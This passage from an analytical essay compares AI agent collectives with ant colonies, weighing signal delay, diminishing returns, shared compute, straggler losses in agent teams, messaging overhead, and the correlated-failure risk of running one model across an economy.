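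Foraging distance corresponds partly to signal delay between AI agents, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give as a reason for local control even in an economy run entirely by AI. Delay matters in high-speed trading and drone combat, and a rover on Mars can't wait minutes for instructions. It hardly matters for most office work, because a signal crosses 4,000 km of optical fibre in about 20 milliseconds and an agent usually takes seconds to reply.

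Foragers also travel farther because a large colony uses up the food nearby. Similarly, an AI collective that has taken the most valuable jobs has to move on to less valuable ones, so its returns fall as it grows. Splitting the collective would not help, because both halves would still be choosing from the same jobs, whereas two ant colonies in separate places each have their own food nearby. A low exponent with this cause is therefore not a reason to prefer several systems to one.

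Nest space corresponds to chips and electricity, and all collectives draw on the same limited supply of these. Two collectives need as many chips as one with the same total number of agents, so this shortage doesn't favour splitting either. Crowding around the brood is more like several agents editing the same files. Putting agents on separate projects avoids that, whether the projects have one owner or several.

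Insects that hand over loads wait less in larger groups because any free nestmate can take a load. But a team of agents often has to wait for every member to finish, and a larger team is more likely to include a slow one. If each agent has a 1% chance of getting stuck on a step, a team of ten is held up on about 10% of steps and a team of 100 on about 63%. These losses also vary between models. On jobs with mostly independent parts, Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short of the speed that Amdahl's law allows, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short. The teams had no more than five agents, so this result is only weak evidence about teams of hundreds.

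### Losses that only agents have

Agents can spend much of their effort reading one another's messages. If 1,000 agents each message every other agent, they send 999,000 messages, compared with 1,000 if each reports to a centre. In one analysis, each harvester ant made about as many contacts in a large colony as in a small one, so the ants seem to avoid this problem. Teams of agents with layers of managers could avoid it too. Millidge's direct exchange of internal states might make the effort negligible, but current teams mostly communicate in text.

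Identical errors are harder to avoid. Even genetically identical ants differ enough in their responses to divide up the work, but copies of one model often give the same wrong answer. Running different models helps, but splitting a collective doesn't if both halves run the same model, even under separate owners.

Suppose any model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the whole economy runs on one model, there is a 5% chance that everything fails together. If two models each run half of it and their flaws are independent, the chance of total failure drops to 0.25%, though the chance that at least half fails rises to nearly 10%. The average share of the economy that fails is the same, so the second model is worth having only if total failure is more than twice as bad as losing half. Developers who train on similar data may produce models with similar flaws, which would reduce the benefit.

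A shared flaw is more dangerous when there are rivals, because they gain most from learning to exploit the most common model. Millidge describes the same mechanism in ecosystems. A single owner can protect itself by running several different models, but it would then lose some of the uniformity that Dai and Shulman rely on to make coordination easy.
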